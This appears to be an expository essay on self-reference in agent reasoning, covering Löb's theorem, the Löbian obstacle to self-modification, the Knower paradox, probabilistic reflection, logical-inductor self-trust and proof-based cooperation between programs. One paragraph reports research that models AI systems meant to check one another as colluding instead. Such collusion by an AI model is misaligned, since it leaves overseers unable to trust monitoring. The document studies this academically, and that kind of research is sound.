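The machine's designers could let it act on □A (the statement that A is provable) as well as on A. Weaver gives two cases where this is not enough. In one, the machine needs the general statement "for every n, A(n)" and has proved that every instance is provable, but it still cannot infer the general statement. No consistent system of this kind can always make that inference, because it would then prove its own consistency. For example, PA can prove that every statement of the form "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable, because either a calculation confirms the statement or n does code such a proof, in which case PA is inconsistent and proves everything. If PA could infer from this that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would prove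 its own consistency.

In the other case, the machine proves "A is true or A is provable" without proving either half, though a proof of either half would allow it to act.

The designers also cannot tell the machine to ignore the difference between "provable" and "true". PA proves that if "PA is consistent" is provable, then "0 = 1" is provable. Deleting both uses of "is provable" leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

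### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that can rewrite its own program has to judge proofs that nobody has found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how it arises in a simple design.

The agent has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted program suggests another action and provides a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the fallback.

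Now suppose that the suggestion is to rewrite the agent into a successor with the same design, the same axioms and a fallback at least as good as the current one. The agent needs to prove that this is acceptable, and the natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor will take either its fallback action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. If it has proved that an action is at least as good, then the action is at least as good.
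3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback.

The agent can prove step 1 by inspecting the successor's program. Step 2 is an instance of □A → A, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it for every action only if its axioms already imply that no action is worse than the fallback.

The agent cannot avoid the problem by leaving its program unchanged, because its identical future self is also a successor. Fallenstein and Soares apply this point to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a faulty proof and happen to adopt the best possible policy. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite would be strictly better than staying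 as it is.

Adding step 2 as an axiom would make the agent's system inconsistent. The procrastination paradox is an informal example of what could go wrong. An agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same position at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, it will either press the button at the next step or find a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it may as well wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

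An agent that uses ZFC alone cannot complete this argument, so it falls back on pressing the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also blocks a bad argument. A workaround has to let the agent approve safe successors without letting it procrastinate.

### Trusting other systems

The simplest workaround is for each successor to use a weaker system than the agent that built it. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the axioms needed for step 2. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, but after seven rewrites the agent is back to ZFC and cannot approve another successor in this way. Starting with a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many.

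An endless series of systems, each trusting the next, would avoid this limit. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed one in which each system proves that the next one proves only true statements. But these systems, though consistent, are unsound, meaning that they prove some false statements (Fallenstein 2013, *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*).

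Fallenstein gives a series of systems that are sound if ZFC is consistent. System Tₙ consists of PA and one more axiom: if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. For any particular n, PA can check by calculation whether n codes such a proof, so each system proves that the next is consistent. PA cannot prove that this works for every n, because it cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

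Consistency is weaker than truth, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose a calculation can determine what happens by any given time, and the next system proves that the world is never destroyed. If that statement were false, a calculation would show when the world was destroyed, and the system would prove both the statement and its negation. Since the system is consistent, the statement must be true. The same argument fails for "someone presses the button at some time". No finite calculation could refute that statement, so a consistent system might prove it even if nobody ever pressed the button.

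Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward can also have the required form if later rewards count for less and all the quantities are rational and computable. An agent with such a goal could justify an unlimited series of rewrites. Each successor would still use a slightly weaker system, because Tₙ proves everything Tₙ₊₁ does and also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. By one standard measure of strength, though, all the systems from some point on are equal.

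There is little room to extend this method to all goals. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) consider 2-consistency, a stronger condition that also excludes false theorems of the form "there is an x such that every y passes a given check". They state that no program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent systems in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Every sound system is 2-consistent, so any endless series of sufficiently strong systems that a program can list must either include an unsound system or lack full trust in the next system at some step.

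### Trusting what is assertible

Weaver keeps one system and changes what allows the machine to act. A new predicate, "assertible", applies to sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but it may not assume the reverse.

The system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It also has an axiom that if every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. A machine that may act when a statement A is assertible can therefore handle both difficult cases. If it knows that every instance of a general statement is provable, then every instance is assertible, and so is the general statement. If it knows that A is true or provable, A is assertible either way.

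Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, this system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. That proof is carried out outside the system, however. The machine can prove that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent. Adding a general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible" would make the system inconsistent. When reasoning about assertibility, the machine also cannot use the law that every statement is either true or false, because it would then have to accept a contradiction as assertible.

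Some weak systems of arithmetic can prove their own consistency, at least for certain kinds of proof, but they cannot assume that any two numbers have a product. An agent that used one would lose much of the mathematics it needs to reason about programs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximize expected utility instead of requiring proofs.

### Knowledge and belief without introspection

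Ahrenbach argues that Löb's theorem also undermines the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The logic S5 has necessitation, distribution and positive introspection. If an agent can also form sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then A", the proof of Löb's theorem works for K as well as for □. S5 also contains the truth axiom, K A → A, for every A, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every statement, true or false. Hintikka's logic S4, which drops only negative introspection, has the same problem.

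In KD45, the trouble comes from the requirement that the agent never believe a contradiction. If B stands for "the agent believes that" and ⊥ for a contradiction, this requirement is B⊥ → ⊥. By necessitation, the agent believes the requirement. Löb's theorem then implies B⊥, meaning that the agent believes a contradiction, which the requirement forbids.

Ahrenbach attributes the problem to the introspection axioms and proposes two logics without them. Both keep the truth axiom and necessitation for knowledge, and distribution for both knowledge and belief. They also share the first two principles in the table, and each adds a different one of the last two.

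| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Belief consistency | B A → ¬B ¬A | An agent that believes A does not believe its negation |
| Knowledge implies belief | K A → B A | An agent believes whatever it knows |
| Reasonable Belief | B A → ¬B ¬K A | An agent that believes A does not believe that it fails to know A |
| Supported Belief | B A → ¬K ¬K A | An agent that believes A does not know that it fails to know A |

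Supported Belief is the weaker of the two, since an agent that knew it didn't know A would also believe that it didn't know A. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger axiom, under which an agent that believes A also believes that it knows A. Such an agent seems overconfident. Together with the axiom that knowledge implies belief, the stronger axiom would also restore positive introspection for belief.

Ahrenbach intends these logics for agents that lack perfect information and have good but inconclusive evidence for their beliefs. Such an agent can believe something false after a bad sensor reading, but the logics cannot express how unreliable the sensor is or how strong the belief is. The agent is still logically omniscient, so it never makes a mistake in a proof or leaves one unfinished.

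The new axioms fit badly with threshold belief. After hearing the hum, the lost robot gave a tiled floor a probability of 0.92. With a threshold of 0.9, it believes that the floor is tiled, but it should also believe that it doesn't know this. Reasonable Belief forbids the robot to hold both beliefs. Supported Belief allows both but doesn't allow the robot to know that it lacks this knowledge, although a robot that knows its microphone's error rate could know that.

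### Where self-reference comes from

Standard S5 is consistent, and the four-room flat is a model of it. Every sentence in S5's language is built from shorter ones, so no sentence can contain itself. Ahrenbach's contradiction appears only when someone adds a self-referring sentence.

Suppose we try to add a statement Q to the flat that is true exactly when the robot does not know Q. The robot can feel only the floor, so it cannot tell the kitchen from the pantry. If Q is true in both rooms, the robot knows Q in both, so Q should be false. If Q is false in either room, the robot does not know Q in either, so Q should be true in both. No assignment of truth values works, so S5 implies that no such statement exists.

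Ahrenbach replies that people can understand self-referring sentences and that epistemic logicians already use them to define common knowledge. Under this circular but harmless definition, a statement A is common knowledge when A is true and everyone knows that A is common knowledge.

Suppose two robots are in the same room of the flat. One can identify the floor and the other can see whether there is a window. To find where "this is not the closet" is common knowledge, we start with a list of the other three rooms and keep removing any room where some robot cannot rule out a room that is not on the list.

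- The pantry goes because the robot with the camera cannot tell it from the closet.
- The bedroom goes because the robot that feels the floor cannot tell it from the closet.
- The kitchen then goes because the robot that feels the floor cannot rule out the pantry.

The statement is therefore not common knowledge in any room, although both robots know it in the kitchen. This procedure only removes rooms, so it has to end. It works because the definition of common knowledge refers to common knowledge without putting it after a "not" or in the "if" part of a conditional. Q refers to itself after a "not", and Löb's sentence L refers to itself in the "if" part. Applying a similar procedure to Q would make it true everywhere, then false everywhere, and so on without end. Common knowledge therefore doesn't show that epistemic logic already contains the sentences the argument needs.

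Arithmetic contains self-referring sentences because it treats provability as a predicate of sentences' code numbers. In S5, by contrast, K is an operator that attaches to a sentence, as "not" does. The logician Richard Montague concluded in 1963 that treating necessity as a predicate would mean giving up nearly all of modal logic, the logic of necessity and related notions, whereas treating it as an operator causes no such trouble. Grim (1993) disputes this view of operators. Operators certainly lose this advantage if the language also has a truth predicate for coded sentences, since "the agent knows that sentence number n is true" then works like a predicate. An agent that uses arithmetic to reason about what its own program can prove cannot avoid self-referring sentences, so Ahrenbach's concern is justified for such an agent.

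### The Knower paradox

Dropping introspection does not solve the problem for them. David Kaplan and Montague published the Knower paradox in 1960 as a simplified form of the surprise examination, an older puzzle about a teacher who announces a test on an unexpected day. It concerns a sentence D that means "the agent knows that this sentence is false". De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, set out the derivation, which is short:

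1. D is true if and only if the agent knows ¬D.
2. If the agent knows ¬D, then ¬D is true, by the truth axiom.
3. If D were true, it would therefore be false. So D is false.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it knows ¬D.
5. By line 1, D is true, which contradicts line 3.

The argument requires that what the agent knows is true, that the agent knows its knowledge is true, and that it knows whatever follows from what it knows. The argument does not use positive introspection. Both of Ahrenbach's logics meet these requirements through the truth axiom, necessitation and distribution, so adding D to either logic makes it inconsistent.

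Adding Q, one of the sentences Ahrenbach wants agents to be able to consider, also makes the logic inconsistent. Q is true exactly when the agent does not know Q. By the truth axiom, if the agent knew Q, Q would be true, and so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know Q, which makes Q true. But the agent has now proved Q, so by necessitation it knows Q, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach counts a logic as safe if it lacks one of the conditions used in the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but the truth axiom gives a shorter proof of the same result.

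The belief part of the logics handles self-reference better. In a model with two worlds, where the agent in each world considers only the other possible, the sentence "the agent does not believe this sentence" can be true in one world and false in the other without contradiction. In the world where the sentence is false, the agent believes it but does not believe that it believes it, so the model depends on giving up positive introspection.

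De Vos and colleagues judge solutions to the Knower paradox by three criteria from the philosopher Susan Haack. A solution should give a consistent theory, provide a reason other than the paradox itself to reject the faulty premise, and prevent closely related paradoxes without blocking reasoning we want to keep. There are independent reasons to reject introspection, including Williamson's unmarked clock, but rejecting it does not resolve the paradox.

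Another option is to deny that an agent knows everything it could derive. This is realistic for an agent that reasons slowly, but it offers little protection, because the argument has only five lines and the agent may well work through it. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) instead offers a consistent theory with one knowledge predicate for all sentences, and uses a separate truth predicate to express the principle that knowledge requires truth.

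One can also drop the truth axiom and let K behave like □. Ahrenbach considers this but leaves it to others to defend, since nearly all philosophers hold that knowledge must be true. But knowledge can be true without the agent knowing that it always is. If PA is sound, everything it proves is true, so □A → A holds for every A even though PA cannot prove this in general. The Knower argument then stops at line 4, because the agent cannot use the truth axiom in its own reasoning. However, the agent now faces the Löbian obstacle, because it cannot rely on the reliability of its proofs when it has to approve a successor.

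## Does probability let an agent trust itself?

Let G be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half", and suppose an agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives G a probability below one half, such as 0.3, it is certain that G is true and should give it probability 1. If it gives G a probability of one half or more, it is certain that G is false and should give it probability 0. The agent therefore can't consistently assign G any probability, just as "this sentence is false" can't consistently be called true or false.

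### The probabilistic reflection principle

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a slightly weaker kind of self-knowledge that avoids the contradiction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies the theory of safe AI, published the result in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Under their probabilistic reflection principle, an agent is certain of any strict bounds that its own probabilities in fact satisfy. For every sentence A in its language and all fractions a and b,

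if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

Outside the quotation marks, P is the probability the agent really assigns. Inside them, it is a symbol in the agent's language.

| If P(G) were | The agent would be certain that | P(G) would then have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | P(G) < 1/2, so G is true | 1 |
| Above 1/2 | P(G) > 1/2, so G is false | 0 |
| Exactly 1/2 | P(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower strict bounds around 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

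The agent can avoid contradiction only by giving G a probability of 1/2. It can then locate that probability to within a millionth, but it cannot determine from any strict bounds around 1/2 whether the probability is just below 1/2. It gives that possibility a probability of 1/2, as it should, because that is what G means. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses a sentence with a threshold of 0.3. The agent then assigns a 30% chance to its probability being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being a tiny bit over.

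The bounds have to be strict. If the principle also covered "at least" and "at most", an agent with P(G) = 1/2 would be certain that P(G) is at least 1/2, and therefore that G is false.

The principle also has to be one-way. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows this with the sentence F, "my probability for this sentence is below 1". If P(F) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that and so of F, which would make P(F) equal to 1. So P(F) must be 1, and the agent is certain that P(F) is below 1. This would be a contradiction if every bound the agent was certain of had to hold. Under the one-way principle, it just means that the agent is certain of something false. The error is smaller than any positive fraction, because the agent is also certain that P(F) is above 0.9, 0.99, and every other fraction less than 1.

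A near-converse does hold. If the agent gives any positive probability to "P(A) is at least a and at most b", then P(A) is in that range. Otherwise P(A) would be less than a or greater than b, and the agent would be certain of that and give the range probability zero.

### Why such probabilities exist

Christiano and his co-authors proved that probabilities of this kind exist for any consistent theory that can code its own sentences and describe fractions, such as ZFC. The theory must not already contain the symbol P. Once P joins the language, some coherent assignment gives the theory probability 1 and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence, including sentences about P. The proof has three steps:

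1. Take the set of all coherent assignments that give the theory probability 1. The set is not empty, and any mixture of two of its members is also a member.
2. For each assignment Q in the set, list all the strict bounds that Q satisfies. Let f(Q) be the set of assignments that are certain of everything on that list. This set is not empty either, because the theory puts no restrictions on P and so allows P to stand for Q.
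3. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which shows that some assignment P belongs to its own set f(P). That assignment is certain of all the strict bounds that it satisfies.

The sentence G illustrates the last step. If Q gives G a probability below 1/2, every assignment in f(Q) gives G probability 1. If Q gives G a probability above 1/2, every assignment in f(Q) gives it 0. If Q gives G exactly 1/2, the assignments in f(Q) may give it any probability from 0 to 1, including 1/2. Brouwer's theorem, which logical induction uses to set prices, would not work here because it requires a continuous map, and the probability of G jumps from 1 to 0. Kakutani's theorem allows a map to have a set of values at the jump.

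### What the agent still cannot know

The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to calculate them. If the theory contains PA, no program can calculate them, because Mercier and colleagues showed that no program can calculate coherent probabilities over arithmetic. The principle may also allow several answers. For example, the sentence "My probability for this sentence is above one half" can have probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

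The agent also cannot know that it satisfies the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves that such an agent gives probability 0 to the claim that it is both coherent and reflective. A short argument from the sentence F gives this result. In any world where the claim and F are both true, P(F) is below 1. By the principle, the agent is then certain that P(F) is below 1, which makes P(F) equal to 1, a contradiction. The claim and F therefore cannot both be true, and since the agent is certain of F, it is certain that the claim is false, although the claim is true. According to the post, an agent can satisfy the principle and be certain that it is coherent, but not that it is also reflective.

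F creates another problem for agents that reason about arithmetic. For each ordinary number n, the agent is certain that P(F) is greater than 1 − 1/n. But it is also certain that P(F) is below 1, and therefore that P(F) is no greater than 1 − 1/n for some n, which would have to be larger than every ordinary number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent and reflective assignment gives probability 0 to the worlds that contain only the ordinary numbers. This is the most extreme failure of Gaifman's condition, because the agent is certain of every instance of a general statement and also certain that the statement is false.

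This matters for the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent leaves a button unpressed whenever it assigns a probability above 0.99 to pressing it later. The agent can have reflective probabilities and still wait at every step, while being certain, for each step, that it will wait at that step and also certain that it will eventually press the button. In the worlds it considers possible, it presses the button at a step that comes after all the ordinary ones.

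### Philosophers on self-referring probability

Degrees of belief are "type-free" if they apply to sentences that mention those same degrees of belief. In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie went further and concluded from sentences like G that a rational agent may have to break the probability axioms.

Caie argues partly from accuracy. If an agent gives 1/2 to G and 1/2 to "not G", then G is false, and the squared errors sum to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. No other coherent pair does better. An agent that gives 1/2 to G and 1 to "not G" is incoherent, because the two numbers add up to 1.5, but its squared errors sum to only 0.25. Joyce's theorem, which shows that every incoherent set of degrees of belief has a more accurate alternative, does not apply here because it compares degrees of belief while holding the world fixed, whereas changing one's degree of belief in G can change whether G is true.

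The same method gives odd results for other sentences. The agent's degree of belief in G is 1/2, so "my degree of belief in G is below 1/2" is false, and the most accurate degree of belief in it is 0. But that sentence is equivalent to G, so the method assigns different degrees of belief to equivalent sentences. Catrin Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015, and elsewhere developed a theory that gives some sentences only a range of probabilities.

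That theory, in *How to express self-referential probability*, adapts Saul Kripke's method for truth. It settles sentences in stages, starting with those that do not mention probability, and never settles some sentences that refer to themselves. For such a sentence, the theory may imply only that its probability is at least 0 and at most 1. Campbell-Moore also restates introspection with a truth predicate: if it is true that P(A) is at least r, then the agent is certain that P(A) is at least r. For a sentence like G, neither "P(G) is below 1/2" nor its negation has to be true, so the restated principle does not have to lead to a contradiction.

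*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) relates the choice to the Knower paradox. Necessitation gives every theorem probability 1, and the truth axiom says that everything with probability 1 is true. Together they lead to a contradiction, so a type-free theory must give up at least one of them. Christiano and his co-authors keep necessitation, and the truth axiom fails because their agent is wrongly certain about F.

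Self-reference also conflicts with Dorst's Simple Trust, under which an agent that learns that the right degree of belief in A is at least t should be at least t confident of A. Suppose the agent treats its own probabilities as the right ones. If it learns that P(G) is at least 1/2, it learns that G is false, so it should give G probability 0, but Simple Trust requires a probability of at least 1/2.

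### How a logical inductor trusts its later prices

A logical inductor avoids some of these drawbacks because a program can compute its prices. Let Gₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". After day n, the deductive process can calculate that day's price and settle the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Gₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. They also prove that the inductor learns strict bounds on its current prices, much as the reflection principle requires, but only in the limit.

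The agent also comes to trust its future self. For a sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, … that a fast program can write down, and a later day f(n), such as n², their self-trust theorem is roughly

Pₙ(Aₙ | the price of Aₙ on day f(n) is above p) ≥ about p,

with the approximation improving as n grows.

A trader enforces this. Suppose L is "the price of A on day f(n) will be above 80 cents". Today the agent prices L at 50 cents and "A and L" at 30 cents, so its probability for A given L is only 0.60. The trader buys one share of "A and L" for 30 cents and sells 0.8 shares of L for 40 cents, which leaves it with 10 cents. If L turns out false, the trader owes nothing. If L is true, the trader owes 80 cents, but its share of "A and L" is equivalent to a share of A, which it can sell for more than 80 cents. Either way, the trader keeps at least 10 cents. If the agent made this mistake forever, the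 trader could exploit the market.

The exact theorem uses a blurred threshold, so a later price just above p counts only in part. With a sharp threshold, sentences about their own later prices would cause the same problem for the theorem that G causes for Simple Trust.

This trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agent does not have to prove that its later beliefs will be true. The theorem concerns its probabilities, which need never reach 1. A logical inductor that starts from PA can also come to trust a stronger system. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if ZFC is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to ZFC having no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1, for any computable f, however fast it grows. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the agent learns to distrust them, even when their shortest contradictions are very long.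 However, a system with no short contradictions can still have false theorems.

### What self-trust does not provide

Like the other guarantees of logical induction, the self-trust theorem holds only in the limit. An agent that has to decide once whether to hand control to a successor therefore cannot tell whether it has run long enough for its trust to be well founded. The theorem also covers only later prices from the same market, so trusting a successor with a rewritten program would need a separate argument.

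A reader's comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows how an agent with reflective probabilities can still make a bad choice. Let K be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.1". Then P(K) = 0.1. The agent must choose one of two boxes.

| Choice | Payment | Expected payment, with P(K) = 0.1 | Expected payment if P(K given this choice) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $10 if K is false, nothing if K is true | $9 | $4 |
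| Box B | $5 | $5 | Not applicable |

Box A looks better, but suppose the agent is certain that it will take box B. The reflection principle does not constrain the agent's probabilities conditional on an action it is certain it won't take, so the agent may give K a probability of 0.6 conditional on taking box A. Box A then seems worth only $4, so the agent takes box B, as it expected. It sees nothing afterwards that shows it was wrong about box A.

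The self-trust theorem leaves a similar gap. In its exact form, it compares the probability the agent assigns to "A and L" with p times the probability it assigns to L. If the agent is nearly certain that L is false, both values are close to zero, whatever the agent believes about A given L.

### Two programs that cooperate by proof

Probability also takes away something that Löb's theorem provides. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two rational players seem bound to get 1 point each.

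Open-source game theory studies games whose players are programs that can read each other's code. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it won't cooperate with a program whose code differs by even one character. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

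When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let x be "both programs cooperate". The argument that they do cooperate is short:

1. Suppose PA proves x. Then PA proves of each program that it cooperates.
2. Each program finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it cooperates too, and x is true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning about the two programs, so PA proves □x → x.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves x. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

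The two programs can have different code, as long as each follows FairBot's rule. A program that always defects gains nothing from FairBot if PA is sound, because there is then no proof in PA that the defector cooperates. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though defecting would earn it the 5 points. A variant called PrudentBot defects against such a program and still cooperates with FairBot. To do this, it also has to check how its opponent would treat a program that always defects.

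A real program must stop searching for proofs at some point, so *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) adapts the argument to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. These programs cooperate once their length limit is high enough. As in the proof of Löb's theorem, the argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. This avoids an endless regress in which each program must prove that the other proves that it cooperates, and so on.

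In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalized the theory of length-limited programs in the proof checker Lean. They also settled how a program that defects unless it proves its opponent cooperates fares against one that cooperates unless it proves its opponent defects. They are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another but may collude instead, and they model this collusion as mutual cooperation.

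In Duclaux and colleagues' extended model, a program may receive only a probability distribution over possible opponent programs. In their experiments, more information about the opponent led to more cooperation. The probabilities represent uncertainty about which program the opponent is, not about what a known program will do.

### Why the argument fails for threshold belief

Suppose each FairBot cooperates if it assigns the other's cooperation a probability above c = 0.9. Let x be the statement that both cooperate, and let B x mean that P(x) > c. If both programs share the same probabilities and P(x) > c, both cooperate, so B x → x still holds. But x no longer follows, because if both assign probability 1 to mutual defection, both defect and their prediction is correct. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the reflection principle.

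Löb's theorem fails here because an agent can be certain of B x → x without believing x. As Demski explains in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), someone can think their belief about x is very probably accurate while giving x a low probability. For example, if P(x) is 0.01, the agent is certain that it does not believe x, so it is certain that "if I believe x, then x" is true. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails, because it needs the distribution axiom, which does not hold for B.

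When Löb's theorem fails, an agent can trust itself, but two agents can no longer cooperate by the argument above. Demski still sees a reason to want a probabilistic replacement, because cooperation that relies on Löb's theorem is fragile. Whether two agents cooperate can depend on whether they use PA or a slightly stronger system, although that should hardly matter if they are confident that both systems are sound.

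### Payor's lemma

Andrew Critch's 2023 paper *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* presents another way to prove cooperation, using a lemma by James Payor. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distribution, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
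| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", in the sense that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will cooperate. The assumption in line 3 is that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The lemma shows that such a group cooperates.

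The proof needs neither positive introspection nor a sentence that refers to itself. Critch estimates that it takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. The proof also allows group members to use different proof systems, provided that each extends PA.

For agents that rely on proof, the lemma may not lead to new behaviour. Suppose an agent cooperates exactly when it can prove "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". In symbols, A ↔ □(□A → B), where A means that the agent cooperates and B that its opponent does. A comment under Critch's post shows that this is equivalent to A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule:

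- If A is true, the agent has the required proof, and PA can verify this. So PA proves A, and it also proves □A. By distribution, it then proves B.
- If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so A is true.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented an agent of this kind as a new FairBot in March 2026. In the title of a July follow-up, the same author reported that it "was just the original FairBot". The equivalence relies on distribution and positive introspection, so it need not hold for threshold belief.

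### A probabilistic version of the lemma

Demski showed that the lemma still holds when threshold belief replaces proof: if the agent's system proves B(B x → x) → x, it proves x. Only the justification for line 2 of the six-line proof changes. The sentence x → (B x → x) is a theorem, so by weak distribution the agent gives B x → x at least as high a probability as x. The proof never combines two uncertain beliefs, so it does not need the full distribution axiom.

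The new rule also removes the outcome in which two agents defect only because they expect to. Suppose x is true exactly when B(B x → x) is true, and suppose P(x) is below c. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain that they do not believe x, so they are certain of B x → x. Their rule then makes them cooperate. Since they can work this out, P(x) should be 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is below c.

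The agents can have different thresholds. Suppose three agents share probabilities but have thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Each cooperates if its probability for "if P(x) is above 0.95, then x" exceeds its own threshold. If that probability is above 0.95, all three cooperate, so the lemma applies with c = 0.95.

The proof relies on two rules. Every theorem must have probability 1, and whenever "if A then B" is a theorem, the system must prove that P(A) is at most P(B). These rules apply to sentences about P itself, and Demski left open whether they are consistent with the other probability axioms.

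A method that logicians use for theories of truth indicates that the two rules are consistent. Start with any assignment p₀. Let p₁ give 1 to each sentence that is true when P stands for p₀, and 0 to all others. Define p₂ from p₁ in the same way, and so on. Every theorem is true from some point on, because its proof uses the two rules only finitely many times. "0 = 1" is never true, so it cannot be a theorem. But from p₁ on, the assignments contain only 0s and 1s, so the argument does not show that an uncertain agent can satisfy the rules.

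A follow-up post tried to show this with the probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors, treating every sentence with probability 1 as a theorem. The reflection principle covers nearly every case. Suppose "if A then B" has probability 1. If P(B) is above c, the agent is certain that it believes B, and if P(A) is below c, it is certain that it does not believe A. Either way, it is certain that if it believes A, it believes B. The exception is when both probabilities are exactly c, where the principle doesn't determine what the agent thinks it believes. No choice of c avoids this, because "my probability for this sentence is below c" always has probability c. The post's author later noted that its framing was somewhat confused, but stood by some of its core intuitions.

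### Agents that cooperate with known defectors

Even if the rules are consistent, an agent that follows them may be easy to exploit. Let x mean that the other program cooperates, and suppose the agent cooperates exactly when it believes B x → x. If it meets a program that it knows will always defect, it gives x probability 0, so it is certain that it does not believe x. It is therefore certain of B x → x and cooperates with the defector.

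Readers of Critch's post worried that a proof-based agent would cooperate whenever it could prove that no proof of x exists. Payor's approach avoids this problem because PA, if consistent, cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. An agent with reflective probabilities, however, can be certain that it does not believe something.

Requiring the agent to also give its opponent's cooperation a probability above c would protect it from known defectors. But two such agents that are certain of each other's defection would both defect, as two FairBots with threshold beliefs can. In November 2025, Demski was still unsure how to turn the probabilistic lemma into a general decision procedure. The summary page *Payor's Lemma* on the discussion site LessWrong still treated the probabilistic version as unsettled in May 2026.
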